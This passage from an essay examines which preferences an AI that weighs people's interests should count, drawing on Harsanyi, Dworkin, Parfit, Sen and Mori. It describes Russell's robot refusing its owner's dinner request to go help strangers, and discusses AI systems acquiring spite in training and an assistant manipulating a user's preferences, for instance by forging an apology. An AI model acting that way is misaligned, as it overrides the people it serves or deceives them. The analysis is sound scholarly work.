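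This answers the objection only if the machine can account for unfairness in some other way. Adding up well-being gives a reason to move money to people who have little, but no reason to value equal pay for equal work in itself. A designer who ignores resentment should therefore include a separate principle of fairness, or the machine will miss some real injustices.

Envy is also poor evidence of injustice. Russell observes that people usually envy visible things, such as possessions and status, and may not see how hard someone worked for them. If Alice is paid more because she works nights, Bob might resent her just as much. Harsanyi knew that his list needed a better foundation. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed that people are obliged to respect only legitimate interests, but he gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi thought that a satisfactory theory of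 the difference between legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion.

### Pride and self-respect

Russell himself worries about ignoring pride, which might be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. He cites social identity theorists, who hold that people's self-esteem depends on their standing within their group and on how that group compares with others.

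A defender of the filter can say that self-respect is good for Alice and so is already part of $w_A$. This works well for a carpenter who is proud of a well-made table, but less well for a runner whose self-respect depends on beating her rivals, because her well-being falls whenever theirs rises. If the machine counts her self-respect in full, it lets in the comparison with her rivals that the filter was meant to exclude; otherwise, it ignores something that matters a great deal to her.

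Chang's rule helps with races and chess matches, since everyone who enters has agreed to be compared. But nobody agrees to be the poorer neighbour who makes someone else feel successful. In that case it seems better to ignore the richer neighbour's pride and look for other ways to support their self-respect.

### Wanting someone punished

The woman who wants her attacker to suffer in prison may be moved by malice or by a sense of justice. Chang explains that Harsanyi separated people's moral preferences from their personal ones and used only the personal ones to calculate social utility. Harsanyi excludes the woman's wish in either case, as antisocial if it comes from malice and as a moral preference if it is a judgement about what the man deserves.

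The man might still go to prison. Russell accepts that revenge helps keep members of a community in line, but he thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Such a policy weighs the harm to the person punished against the benefits to everyone else.

That would protect the public, but it might not give the woman what she wants. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, discusses a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found signs that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Suppose the attacker has since been paralysed and can't hurt anyone, and that releasing him quietly wouldn't encourage anyone else. A machine that aimed only at deterrence and prevention would let him go, and the woman might be outraged.

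Harsanyi's defenders have to say that the victim was owed safety but not the wrongdoer's suffering. Many people disagree and think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when it does no further good. A machine that excludes the victim's wish is not neutral in that dispute.

### Why leave out only one kind?

Kindness can also reduce a person's share. Suppose 100 people each have a caring factor of 0.02 towards Alice and 0.01 towards Bob. They wish both well, so the filter removes nothing. But the weights come to 3 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and the machine gives her 69 units and him 31. Without the filter, it would make the same division if the 100 people were indifferent to Alice and each had a factor of about −0.0033 towards Bob. Chang describes a white man with unequal goodwill, who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do.

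The two crowds still want different things. Alice's friends want her to do well, and Bob's smaller share is a side effect. If there were more to go around, they would be glad for both to have plenty. People who hate Bob want him to do badly, so no increase in resources would satisfy both them and him. Someone with goodwill towards everybody can therefore share all the kind wishes at once, but not the hostile ones.

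This explains why Harsanyi treats kindness and hostility differently, but not why Alice should get a larger share for being popular. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to giving people more for being popular, and he wanted to leave out kindness as well as hostility.

### Could a machine learn to be hostile?

A machine that studies Alice closely enough to help her will learn that she wishes Bob ill. Russell argues that the machine would not come to wish Bob ill itself, just as criminologists don't become criminals by studying them. A robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what vegetarians want to eat, but it would still cook meat for the neighbours if its owner allowed it. Russell also describes an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine watching him would learn that he badly wants his children to succeed, rather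 than learning to take bribes, and it would look for ways to help that don't make others worse off.

In Russell's design, Alice's caring factor is a number in the machine's model of her, and learning that number doesn't change the machine's objective. But a machine that counts every preference would still act on Alice's malice, and Bob would get only 20 units. He gets 50 because the filter excludes that malice. Russell allows for such a filter when he says that machines may need to treat people differently if they actively want others to suffer.

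Developers can also train AI systems to imitate people directly, without separating what people want from what the system wants. Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk define spite as being intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They list inference from human preferences among four ways AI systems might acquire it. A system trained to imitate someone who often retaliates, even when retaliating does that person no good, could match the examples by coming to value retaliation for its own sake.

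An AI system could learn spite from people who are not spiteful. Negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, and a system trained on their hard bargaining might infer hostility they never felt. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, while a desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Because their argument is conceptual, they identify ways spite could arise but do not establish how likely any of them is.

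Harsanyi's filter would not solve this problem, because the hostility would be among the machine's own goals. Developers would have to act during training. Macé and colleagues suggest removing spiteful examples from the data, telling people who provide demonstrations what to avoid, and penalising spiteful behaviour. They still want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers would need tests that distinguish useful punishment from spite. Competitors might also offer worse deals to an AI they believed to be less spiteful, though the researchers expect this effect to be fairly small.

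Spite can also develop when there is no hostile person to learn from. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, examine a game in which two players each choose a level of activity, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The first player's payoff is

$$a_1(\kappa a_2 + m - a_1)$$

and the second player's has the same form. The number $m$ is positive and fixed. When $\kappa$ is negative, each player's activity harms the other, as when two firms flood the same market. Each player acts to maximise their own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the other's, so $\alpha$ works like a caring factor. Evolution then favours the values of $\alpha$ that bring the highest payoffs.

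Earlier research found that the only stable value is $\alpha = \kappa/(2 - \kappa)$. If $\kappa$ is −1, $\alpha$ is −1/3, so evolution favours hostility. A player known to be spiteful keeps its activity high, so the other player does best by cutting back. But when both players are spiteful, neither gains this advantage, and each earns about 16 percent less than if both were selfish.

DiGiovanni and colleagues find that spite is no longer the only stable outcome if players can commit to a fixed level of activity. In their simulations, spite becomes stable again when players face many different games and are penalized enough for having a separate strategy for each. The model assumes that players know each other's preferences, which real competitors often try to hide. Macé and colleagues warn of a more direct risk when developers keep whichever AI system scores highest against the others, since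 a system can then win by making its rivals do worse. They recommend choosing systems by their absolute performance.

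## The view that only preferences about one's own life count

Chang notes that by 1988 Harsanyi had changed his view again and come to agree with Ronald Dworkin that a utilitarian should leave out every preference about other people, including kind ones. A machine that adds up only $w_A$ and $w_B$ divides the 100 units equally whether Alice and Bob love each other, hate each other or have never met. Bob has no reason to hide his affection, and Alice can't gain by being spiteful or pretending to be.

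### Sarah's admirers

Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about what other people should get. Either kind can lead someone to support the same policy. In an example that Chang quotes, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might have a personal preference for the exclusion because it improves his own chances of a place, or an external preference for it because he has contempt for black people.

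In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin argues that utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats them as equals, weighing all preferences only by their strength, and that counting external preferences undermines this equality. Nobody would accept a constitution under which the preferences of one citizen, Sarah, counted double. But suppose the constitution is neutral, and a surprising number of people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If officials count those wishes too, Sarah gets far more than she otherwise would. Dworkin thinks this defeats equality just as much as writing her privilege into the constitution would.

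A utilitarian can reply that officials can count the disappointment of Sarah's admirers without agreeing with them. Dworkin answers with the case of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. If everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, the Nazi's theory of justice is false, and officials have a duty to defeat it. They can't also have a duty to work as hard for what the Nazi wants as for anything else.

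Chang finds this awkward for the utilitarian but not contradictory. A utilitarian can argue against a belief and still think that the disappointment of those who hold it matters, but would then have to carry out theories they reject whenever enough people hold them. He also thinks the argument excludes too much, because it disqualifies every political theory other than utilitarianism, including John Rawls's egalitarian one. It also fits Sarah's admirers badly, since they may simply be fond of her and have no theory about what she deserves.

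He keeps Dworkin's conclusion but gives a simpler argument for it. An observer committed to equal concern for everyone would not let other people's unequal concern decide who gets what. This argument covers a case that the filter on hostility did not, in which 100 people wished both Alice and Bob well but liked Alice more, and Bob got 31 units to her 69. Dworkin would give Bob a right not to lose out because "others care less for him than they do for other people". Critics answer that ignoring the 100 friends' preferences denies those friends equal concern, which is part of the dispute over double counting.

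Dworkin also applied his rule to choices people make about their own lives. If a man lives austerely so that others can have more, Dworkin would not count his preference for austerity, because it depends on a view about what others should have. Chang objects that a planner who accepted this would count the hours environmentalists spend recycling only as a loss, and would have a reason to make them stop. Chang would count moral preferences about how people want to live themselves, but exclude those about what others do or get. An assistant that followed Chang would book a woman's Saturday shift at a food bank, but give no weight to her wish that her neighbours be made to volunteer too.

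### The stranger on the train

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to be dying. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit finding out. The theory that a person's life goes better whenever they get what they want implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

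Parfit contrasts it with what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. In Russell's terms, the recovery raises Parfit's $U$ but not his $w$. A machine that adds up everyone's $U$ would give the stranger's health extra weight because someone who met him on a train felt sorry for him.

In *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980), the philosopher Mark Overvold attacked the same kind of theory with a different argument. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* lists his three conditions for an act of self-sacrifice: the person expects to lose well-being by it, acts voluntarily, and correctly predicts that something else they could do would serve their interests better. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to someone she doesn't know. If her interests consist of whatever she most wants, all things considered, then giving the kidney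 serves them best, because it is what she most wanted to do. On that theory, her act is not a self-sacrifice, and neither is any other free and fully informed act.

Overvold's remedy was to count only desires that cannot be fulfilled unless the person is alive at the time. Parfit's wish that the stranger recover fails this test because it could come true after Parfit's death. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* calls the remedy counterintuitive and rejects desire theories altogether, partly because people don't think an event worthwhile if they don't like it when it happens. The paper argues instead that how good an event is for someone depends on the total gratification it brings them.

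Some philosophers, such as Lukas (2010) in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defend the unrestricted theory. Lukas accepts that Parfit benefits, but says the benefit is the combination of the stranger's recovery and Parfit's wanting it. He values the theory's breadth, which lets it explain why a contented businessman is badly off if his family and colleagues secretly despise him. But the Success Theory explains this equally well, because the businessman's wish for real love and respect is about his own life.

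The defenders have a better answer to Overvold. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) argues that even the simplest unrestricted theory leaves room for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. Lukas, for example, measures how well a life goes by the sum of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it, so the donor can get what she most wants today and lose more than that over the next thirty years.

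Other philosophers restrict the theory in ways that don't depend on whose life the desire is about. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* requires the person to be aware of getting what they wanted, so Parfit would benefit if he heard the news. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates what people are merely disposed to pursue from what genuinely attracts them. A man who visits a tedious uncle every Sunday out of duty may want to go only in the first sense, and a machine that inferred his well-being from his diary would overestimate how much the visits benefit him.

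Parfit's example is persuasive about what is good for Parfit, but it has less force against someone who counts preferences for another reason, such as that people should have a say in what the world is like, as voters do. That person can agree that the recovery did nothing for Parfit and still count his wish.

Restricting the machine to preferences about people's own lives doesn't exclude cruel preferences either. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of secretly causing others as much pain as possible. On the Success Theory, that life would be best for him, because the desire is about how he himself lives. The machine would weigh his victims' suffering in full against his preference, but a designer who wanted to give that preference no weight would still need Harsanyi's filter.

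### One book and two readers

The argument from liberty starts with *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970). Sen's example involves two men, now usually known as Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather Prude had to read it.

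| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the only question is whether Prude reads the book or nobody does, a liberal society leaves it to Prude, so it ranks nobody reading the book above Prude reading it. If the only question is whether Lewd reads it or nobody does, that is up to Lewd, so society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, and the Pareto principle requires society to agree with them. The ranking then goes in a circle:

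$$\text{Prude reads} \succ \text{Lewd reads} \succ \text{nobody reads} \succ \text{Prude reads}$$

Whichever option society chooses, its own rules rank another one higher. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

The circle disappears if the machine counts only what each man wants for himself. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so both men's remaining preferences favour Lewd reading it over Prude reading it. Both had favoured Prude reading it when their preferences about each other counted. The machine gives Lewd the book and doesn't make Prude read it.

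The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed resolving the conflict through self-restraint. Craven (1982) explains that the conflict disappears if society contains one "liberal individual", who presses only those preferences that are compatible with what others want in their own protected spheres. If Prude were such a person, he would still refuse to read the book but would stop asking society to keep it from Lewd. The two men would no longer be unanimous, and Lewd would get the book. No official or machine would have to filter Prude's preferences, because he would in effect do it himself, but the proposal does not help if neither man is willing.

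Chang thinks Sen gave up the Pareto principle too quickly. If people can waive their rights, Prude can agree to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't, and both men get something they prefer to Lewd reading it. Liberals generally allow such bargains. This one would be unusually hard to enforce, since somebody would have to make sure Prude really read the book and Lewd never did.

Other critics say that Sen misdescribed liberty. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden counts himself and Robert Nozick among them. On Nozick's account, a right determines who decides something and doesn't rank the outcomes. The difference matters for a machine that predicts preferences, because it could satisfy Sen's condition without letting Lewd decide anything. It could rank Lewd reading the book highest, download it for him and start reading it aloud without asking him.

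### What sovereignty implies

Sen's condition gives each person the final say over at least one pair of options. Mori extends it to every choice that affects only one person. His axiom of individual sovereignty requires that if two options differ only in what happens to Alice, society ranks them as she does. The axiom applies to gambles as well as to outcomes that are certain. It lets a woman keep her motorcycle even if the mild disapproval of a million strangers would otherwise outweigh her preference.

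The theorem also needs an assumption about people's preferences, which Mori calls mutual independence. Alice may care a great deal about Bob's outcomes, but not about how they are paired with hers. In Harsanyi's proof, for example, one coin toss sends out both of them or neither, and another sends out exactly one. Each person has the same chance of going out under either toss, so Alice must be indifferent between the tosses and can't have a preference for going out on the same night as Bob.

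Under this assumption, Alice's utility splits into a part for her own outcome and a part for everyone else's. The first part is her self-regarding utility, which corresponds to $w_A$ in Russell's model. Mori proves that if society also maximises expected utility, it satisfies sovereignty exactly when

$$W = k_1 w_1 + k_2 w_2 + \dots + k_n w_n$$

where every weight $k$ is positive. Other-regarding preferences can affect the weights, but they have no other influence.

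The coin tosses show why. They give Bob the same chances, so sovereignty requires society to rank them as Alice does. She is indifferent, so society must be too. As in Harsanyi's proof, the social value of both going out is then the sum of the social values of each going out alone. Because society ranks gambles over Alice's evening as she does, the value it gives her evening must rise in proportion to her self-regarding utility. Harsanyi derived the corresponding steps from the Pareto principle and got a sum of whole utilities. The theorem also reverses Eden and Piacquadio's result, in which respecting the Pareto principle made society almost unresponsive to what people want for themselves.

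Both conditions are demanding. Mutual independence rules out the more realistic form of envy, where Alice suffers only when Bob is ahead of her, because she would then care whether his good luck came at the same time as her bad luck. Sovereignty rules out requiring a passenger to wear a seatbelt for their own sake. The passenger and society both want to avoid an injury, but the requirement imposes society's more cautious attitude to the risk on the passenger. Mori accepts that people who want other-regarding preferences to count for more can read his theorem as an argument against such a strong sovereignty condition.

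Sovereignty also fails when people disagree about the odds. In one of Mori's examples, Alice believes a plan raises her chance of a good outcome from a quarter to three quarters and leaves Bob's at a half. Bob believes the same plan cuts his chance from three quarters to a quarter and leaves Alice's at a half. Each thinks they alone are affected and should decide, but Alice wants the plan and Bob opposes it. Mori therefore limits the axiom to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

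### Setting the weights

The theorem leaves the weights open, as Harsanyi's did. Mori proposes to take them from people's concern for one another. When donors choose between two charities, or voters support a policy that helps some people more than others, they are already comparing one person's gain with another's. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that person $i$ puts on the own well-being of person $j$, with each person's concern for themselves included. Society's weight on $j$ is then the geometric mean of all these weights:

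$$k_j = (\alpha_{1j} \times \alpha_{2j} \times \dots \times \alpha_{nj})^{1/n}$$

For any two people $j$ and $m$, the ratio $k_j/k_m$ is the geometric mean of everyone's ratios between them.

An ordinary average of the ratios would give different results depending on which person's gain is the unit of comparison. Suppose one person values Alice's gain at four times Bob's and another values the two equally. The average makes Alice's gain worth 2.5 times Bob's. If they instead state the value of Bob's gain relative to Alice's, the ratios are a quarter and one. Their average is 0.625, which makes Alice's gain worth only 1.6 times Bob's. The geometric mean avoids this inconsistency because it gives 2 one way and a half the other.

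Mori derives the rule from three conditions, for a society of at least three people. First, if everyone has the same preferences, those must also be society's preferences. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, when a decision affects only some people, society's ranking of the options must depend only on preferences about those people. Mori calls this third condition independence of outside concerns. For example, if a pupil outside a group changes her mind about her own school, society's ranking of school places for the group must stay the same.

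One attraction of the rule is that nobody has to find out whether a unit of Alice's well-being equals a unit of Bob's, the problem that troubled Jevons and Arrow. If someone measured Bob's well-being in units half the size, the weight each person gives to a unit of it would halve, society's weight would halve too, and every decision would stay the same.

But this part of Mori's theory rests on what he calls a strong assumption, that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else and weighs each person's outcomes as that person does. This excludes malice, indifference and paternalism, so the rule doesn't apply to a town that hates Bob.

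### A gift that everyone wants

Mori gives an example with three people to show that his rule can violate the Pareto principle:

$$U_1 = w_1 + w_2 + w_3$$

$$U_2 = w_1 + w_2 + \tfrac{1}{8} w_3$$

$$U_3 = w_1 + \tfrac{1}{8} w_2 + w_3$$

Person 1 cares about persons 2 and 3 as much as about herself, and they care about her as much as about themselves, but they care little about each other. Everyone puts a weight of 1 on person 1, so her social weight is 1. The weights on person 2 are 1, 1 and 1/8, so person 2's social weight is their geometric mean, 1/2. Person 3's is also 1/2.

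Suppose person 1 can give up 1.05 units of her own well-being so that persons 2 and 3 gain 1 each. Her utility rises by 0.95, and theirs rises by 0.075 each, because their own gain plus an eighth of the other's slightly outweighs their regret at her loss. All three therefore favour the gift. But society counts her loss as 1.05 and each of their gains as a half, so the total is −0.05 and society rejects the gift.

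Equal weights would allow this gift but block others. Suppose a mother has a caring factor of 1.5 towards her son, he has a factor of 0.5 towards her, and she wants to give up 10 units of well-being so that he gains 8. Her utility rises by 2 and his by 3, but the sum of their own well-being falls by 2, so a machine that maximizes that sum would have to stop her. When two people care about each other, equal weights block a mutually wanted gift only if the giver cares more about the recipient than about herself, as many parents do.

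A defender can say that the mother should be free to give away what is hers. Sovereignty doesn't guarantee this, because her gift changes her son's life as well as her own. Chang's priority for unanimous preferences would allow both gifts. A machine that rescales everyone's whole utility to run from zero to one and then adds the results would also allow them. Mori notes that this method satisfies sovereignty too, as long as people care about one another in the way his rule for the weights assumes. It doesn't satisfy independence of outside concerns, because its comparison of two people can change with how much someone cares about a third.

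The refusal is less absurd than it looks if the machine's job is to promote people's well-being, because the mother's gift lowers total well-being. But the refusal doesn't seem to protect anyone. Dworkin wanted to stop other people's feelings from reducing someone's share, and here only the mother's share falls, because she wants to give it up.

### The person with no friends

Mori raises the serious concern that his weights will reflect prejudice if people care less about members of some race, gender or class. A person with many friends or a large family can also count for more than one without. He points out that other methods, including the sum of rescaled utilities, have the same problem.

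The effect can be larger under his rule than in a machine that counts every preference. In the earlier example, 100 people each have a caring factor of 0.02 towards Alice and 0.01 towards Bob. If Alice and Bob care about each other equally, her social weight is nearly twice his, because almost everyone puts twice as much weight on her as on him. Under his rule, the machine gives Alice about 80 units and Bob about 20, compared with 69 and 31 when it adds up whole utilities.

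Under Mori's rule, faint feelings affect the division as much as strong ones, because only the ratio of the caring factors matters. If the factors were 0.0002 and 0.0001, the rule would still give Bob only 20 units, while a machine that adds up whole utilities would divide the units almost equally.

The rule also favours people who care little about others. Mori's argument for the formula needs three people, but the formula can be applied to two. If Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 and Alice has one of 0.01, his weight is 0.1 and hers is about 0.71, and she gets 98 of the 100 units. Bob would get much more if the machine assigned him a similarly low caring factor, so he has a reason to hide how much he cares about her.

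Dworkin's argument counts against this rule as strongly as against Sarah's privilege. A designer persuaded by it could accept Mori's first theorem and set the weights another way, for example by scaling each person's *self-regarding* utility from zero at their worst outcome to one at their best. That would keep affection and prejudice out. But if the machine were only choosing holiday dates, it would treat someone with a mild preference for June as having as much at stake as someone whose wedding was in July.

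Mori suggests that the rule can also be read as a rough description of how existing political systems weigh people against each other. On this reading, prejudice in the weights is a reason to have courts and constitutions, which respond less directly to public opinion and can protect the people the public likes least.

### Where one life ends

This view depends on separating what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Parfit shows how fine the distinction can be with the example of an exile who wants his children's lives to go well but can't communicate with them. Under the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it, his own life goes no worse. But if his children fail partly because he raised them badly, his life does go worse, even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent. The exile could also say that he wants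 to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this isn't really a desire about his own life. That seems right, but a machine would have to make the same judgement about millions of parents, few of whom could say which kind of desire they have.

Even a complete record of someone's preferences sometimes doesn't show which of them are about her own life. In one of Mori's examples, three people share out three houses, and the first person ranks house A above B and B above C. Whenever she moves from A to B, someone else has to move as well. Her ranking therefore fits two explanations: she might like A best for herself, or she might like C best for herself and care even more about which houses are left for the others. No two allocations differ in only one person's house, so sovereignty never applies and places no limits on what society may prefer.

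A fourth house solves this problem because each person can then move without disturbing the others. Allowing a house to stay empty also solves it. The family calendar example from the start works the same way. If the only options are fishing and the gala, the father might choose the gala because he loves his daughter or because fishing bores him. If he can also stay at home, the machine can compare fishing with staying at home, which differ only for him as long as his daughter misses her gala in both cases.

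Spare capacity doesn't help when other people are part of what a person is choosing. Marriage is the clearest example, since no one can change partners without changing someone else's life. Mori also mentions pupils who choose a school for the classmates they would have there. Describing such a pupil's own outcome requires saying where other children go, so mutual independence may fail.

Suppose one girl wants to go to the same school as her best friend, and another girl's parents want a school with no black pupils. Both families can say that the wish concerns their own child's school day. Dworkin's broad rule excludes the parents' wish because it depends on contempt for other people, but it also excludes the ascetic's wish to live simply. Chang's narrower rule allows the ascetic's wish. To exclude the parents' wish, Chang would have to say that it is about where other children may go, but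 the girl's wish to be with her friend is also about where another child goes.

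## The view that a machine should serve one person within duties to others

A machine that adds up people's preferences works for everybody at once, whichever preferences it counts. Russell imagines one such machine, a household robot named Robbie that belongs to Harriet. She comes home from a long day without lunch and asks Robbie to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, suggests she cook for herself, and leaves.

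Robbie has calculated correctly, since Harriet can make her own sandwich. But she paid a lot of money for the robot, and Russell expects that nobody would buy one like it. Companies then wouldn't build any, so nobody in Somalia would benefit either. He calls this the Somalia problem.

His argument is about sales, and it doesn't show that Robbie acted wrongly. A charity might buy such robots for this purpose. But if households are to pay for most of these machines, the machines will have to work mainly for their owners. The fourth view holds that they should, and that an assistant should serve its user much as a lawyer serves a client, while owing certain duties to everyone else.

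### How loyal should Robbie be?

Russell suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to how much she paid. In the simplest version, the robot multiplies her utility by a loyalty weight before adding everyone else's. Suppose a dinner is worth 1 unit to the person eating it, and the help Robbie could give in Somalia that evening is worth 50. Robbie then stays to make Harriet's dinner only if the weight is above 50. But any weight that high would also lead it to spoil 50 neighbours' dinners to save hers.

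A single weight treats failing to help a stranger like harming a neighbour. Most people think Robbie may stay at home rather than help strangers, but may not take the neighbours' food. Duties can reflect this difference by forbidding serious harm to bystanders, even when the user would gain a great deal, while requiring much less help from the robot.

Russell also suggests that robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once. If one robot in a thousand had to go each evening, Harriet would cook for herself about once every three years. His other suggestion is that society could compensate her for the use of Robbie. Helping Somalia would then be a public service, and its size would depend on how much taxpayers cared about people there.

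### What a loyal machine gives Bob

A loyal machine still has to know how its user feels about other people. Suppose Alice's assistant has no duties to anyone else and divides the 100 units from the square-root example to maximise her utility alone:

$$U_A = \sqrt{a} + C_{AB}\sqrt{b}$$

If her caring factor is zero or more, the best division for her has $\sqrt{b} = C_{AB}\sqrt{a}$, so Bob's share is

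$$b = \frac{100\,C_{AB}^2}{1 + C_{AB}^2}$$

The table compares this with the machine that adds both people's full utilities, assuming that Bob is indifferent to Alice.

| Alice's caring factor | Bob's share from her loyal machine | Bob's share from the machine that adds utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 59 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 20 |

With a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob, Alice would rather have 80 units and see him get 20 than have everything, so an assistant that ignored her concern for him would serve Alice herself badly. The same is true of Harriet. If her caring factor towards the people Robbie could help is above 0.02, she would rather Robbie went to help them, so a loyal robot would have to estimate that factor or ask her.

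A loyal assistant also gives its user one less reason to hide their feelings. Bob did better by hiding his affection from a machine that added utilities, but Alice's own assistant divides the units as she would, so she gains nothing by hiding hers.

But Bob now depends on Alice's kindness. Even if her factor is 0.2, he gets only 4 units, and if she is selfish, he gets nothing. Russell notes that a utilitarian robot would protect Bob from a selfish Alice who was ready to leave him starving. A purely loyal robot would help her leave him starving. If she is even slightly hostile, the loyal robot has a reason to destroy things Bob already has, though she gains nothing else by it. A machine that adds their utilities has such a reason only when her factor is below −1.

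A duty not to take what belongs to Bob changes this. Suppose 30 of the 100 units are already his. If Alice is selfish, her assistant can give her at most 70. With a factor of 0.5, she prefers an 80/20 division and would still like ten of his units, so Bob needs the duty even when Alice is fairly kind. If he owned only 10 units, she would give him another 10 without it. The duty sets a minimum for Bob, and Alice's kindness can add to it. Their utilities don't determine that minimum, so someone has to decide beforehand what belongs to Bob.

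### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever harm it does to others. They call a system socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people outside an arrangement.

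In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The program picks up race indirectly from names, addresses and schools, so its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted got something he didn't want. In the other example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and carries on. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

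Ted needs a better program, but that wouldn't help with Mark, whose goals conflict with other people's. For his case, Korinek and Balwit turn to governance.

Economists have long studied how an employer can get a worker with goals of their own to act in the employer's interest. Korinek and Balwit point out that with AI, the task is instead to give the agent its goals. This matters for bystanders, who are protected today partly because workers are *not* perfectly aligned with their employers. If Alice told a human assistant to cheat Bob, the assistant might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but a machine with only perfect direct alignment to Alice would comply.

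Korinek and Balwit use ideal social alignment as a benchmark, in which a system follows a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for society as a whole. The sums of $U$ or $w$ in earlier sections are social welfare functions. Korinek and Balwit consider the ideal unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. A society might agree that a clean river is better than a poisoned one without agreeing on whether Alice and Bob should split their units 69/31 or 50/50.

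Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws, markets and architecture to bring operators into line. For Mark, a law might make him liable for some of the damage, advertisers might leave, or engineers might limit how fast posts can spread. They want society to enforce its existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI, and to design new norms that apply directly to the systems.

The concept of an externality leaves open which losses count. Suppose Bob's assistant wins him a pay rise, and Alice is miserable because she envies him. Her $U$ has fallen, but her $w$ hasn't. Whether the pay rise harmed her depends on which of the two society means by welfare, and the other three views differ on this. A partial ordering makes the disagreement less pressing, because a society can outlaw poisoning rivers before it has decided whether envy counts as harm.

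### Norms for a role

A more radical proposal is that a machine should not take preferences as its target, even when it serves only one person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that matching a person's preferences assumes those preferences are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". Once the preferences change or conflict, it becomes unclear what it means to be aligned with that person.

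Alice's caring factor, for example, depends on how Bob treats her, what her friends say about him, and perhaps what her assistant shows her. Suppose she and Bob have quarrelled, and her assistant raises the factor from 0 back to 0.5. It could do this by reminding her how he helped her last winter, or by forging an apology. If she never discovers the forgery, she may end up with the same preferences either way. Russell's equations include the new factor but not how she came by it.

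For an assistant that aimed only at high utility, changing Alice's preferences might be easier than satisfying them. Russell thinks something similar has already happened on social media, where algorithms designed to get clicks learned to make users' preferences more predictable. To rule out the forged apology, a designer needs a standard for how an assistant may influence people, and can't derive that standard from the preferences the assistant influences.

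Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role. A narrow system would follow standards for its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate these norms, including people who never use the system. Job applicants don't operate Ted's screening program, but they and employers could agree that it should judge people on evidence relevant to the job.

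In the same paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the method that Fickinger and colleagues used, in which a robot maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. They argue that aggregating everyone's preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misrepresent what they want, as it did for Bob. They also argue that it fits poorly with the many uses people have for AI. They would prefer many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for it, to one powerful system following all of humanity's preferences. They offer the paper as a research agenda and keep their arguments brief to cover a wide range of topics.

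Agreement can prevent ordinary spite, but not stronger spite. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an assistant that could reduce the other person's well-being by one unit just to please its user. If Alice and Bob both have a caring factor of −0.5 and both assistants do this, each person loses one unit and gets half a unit of pleasure from the other's loss, so both would agree to a ban. If both factors are −1.5, each gains half a unit overall, and neither would agree.

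A defender could appeal to what reasonable people *would* accept and say that nobody this hateful is being reasonable. That may be right, but this reply applies Harsanyi's filter again, this time to the people who write the rules, and someone has to decide who counts as reasonable.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI companies already publish something like norms for a role, though they write the norms themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the company's position on the Somalia problem clear. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models are not supposed to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Instead, they follow a "chain of command" that settles whose instructions take priority, so a robot built this way would make Harriet her dinner.

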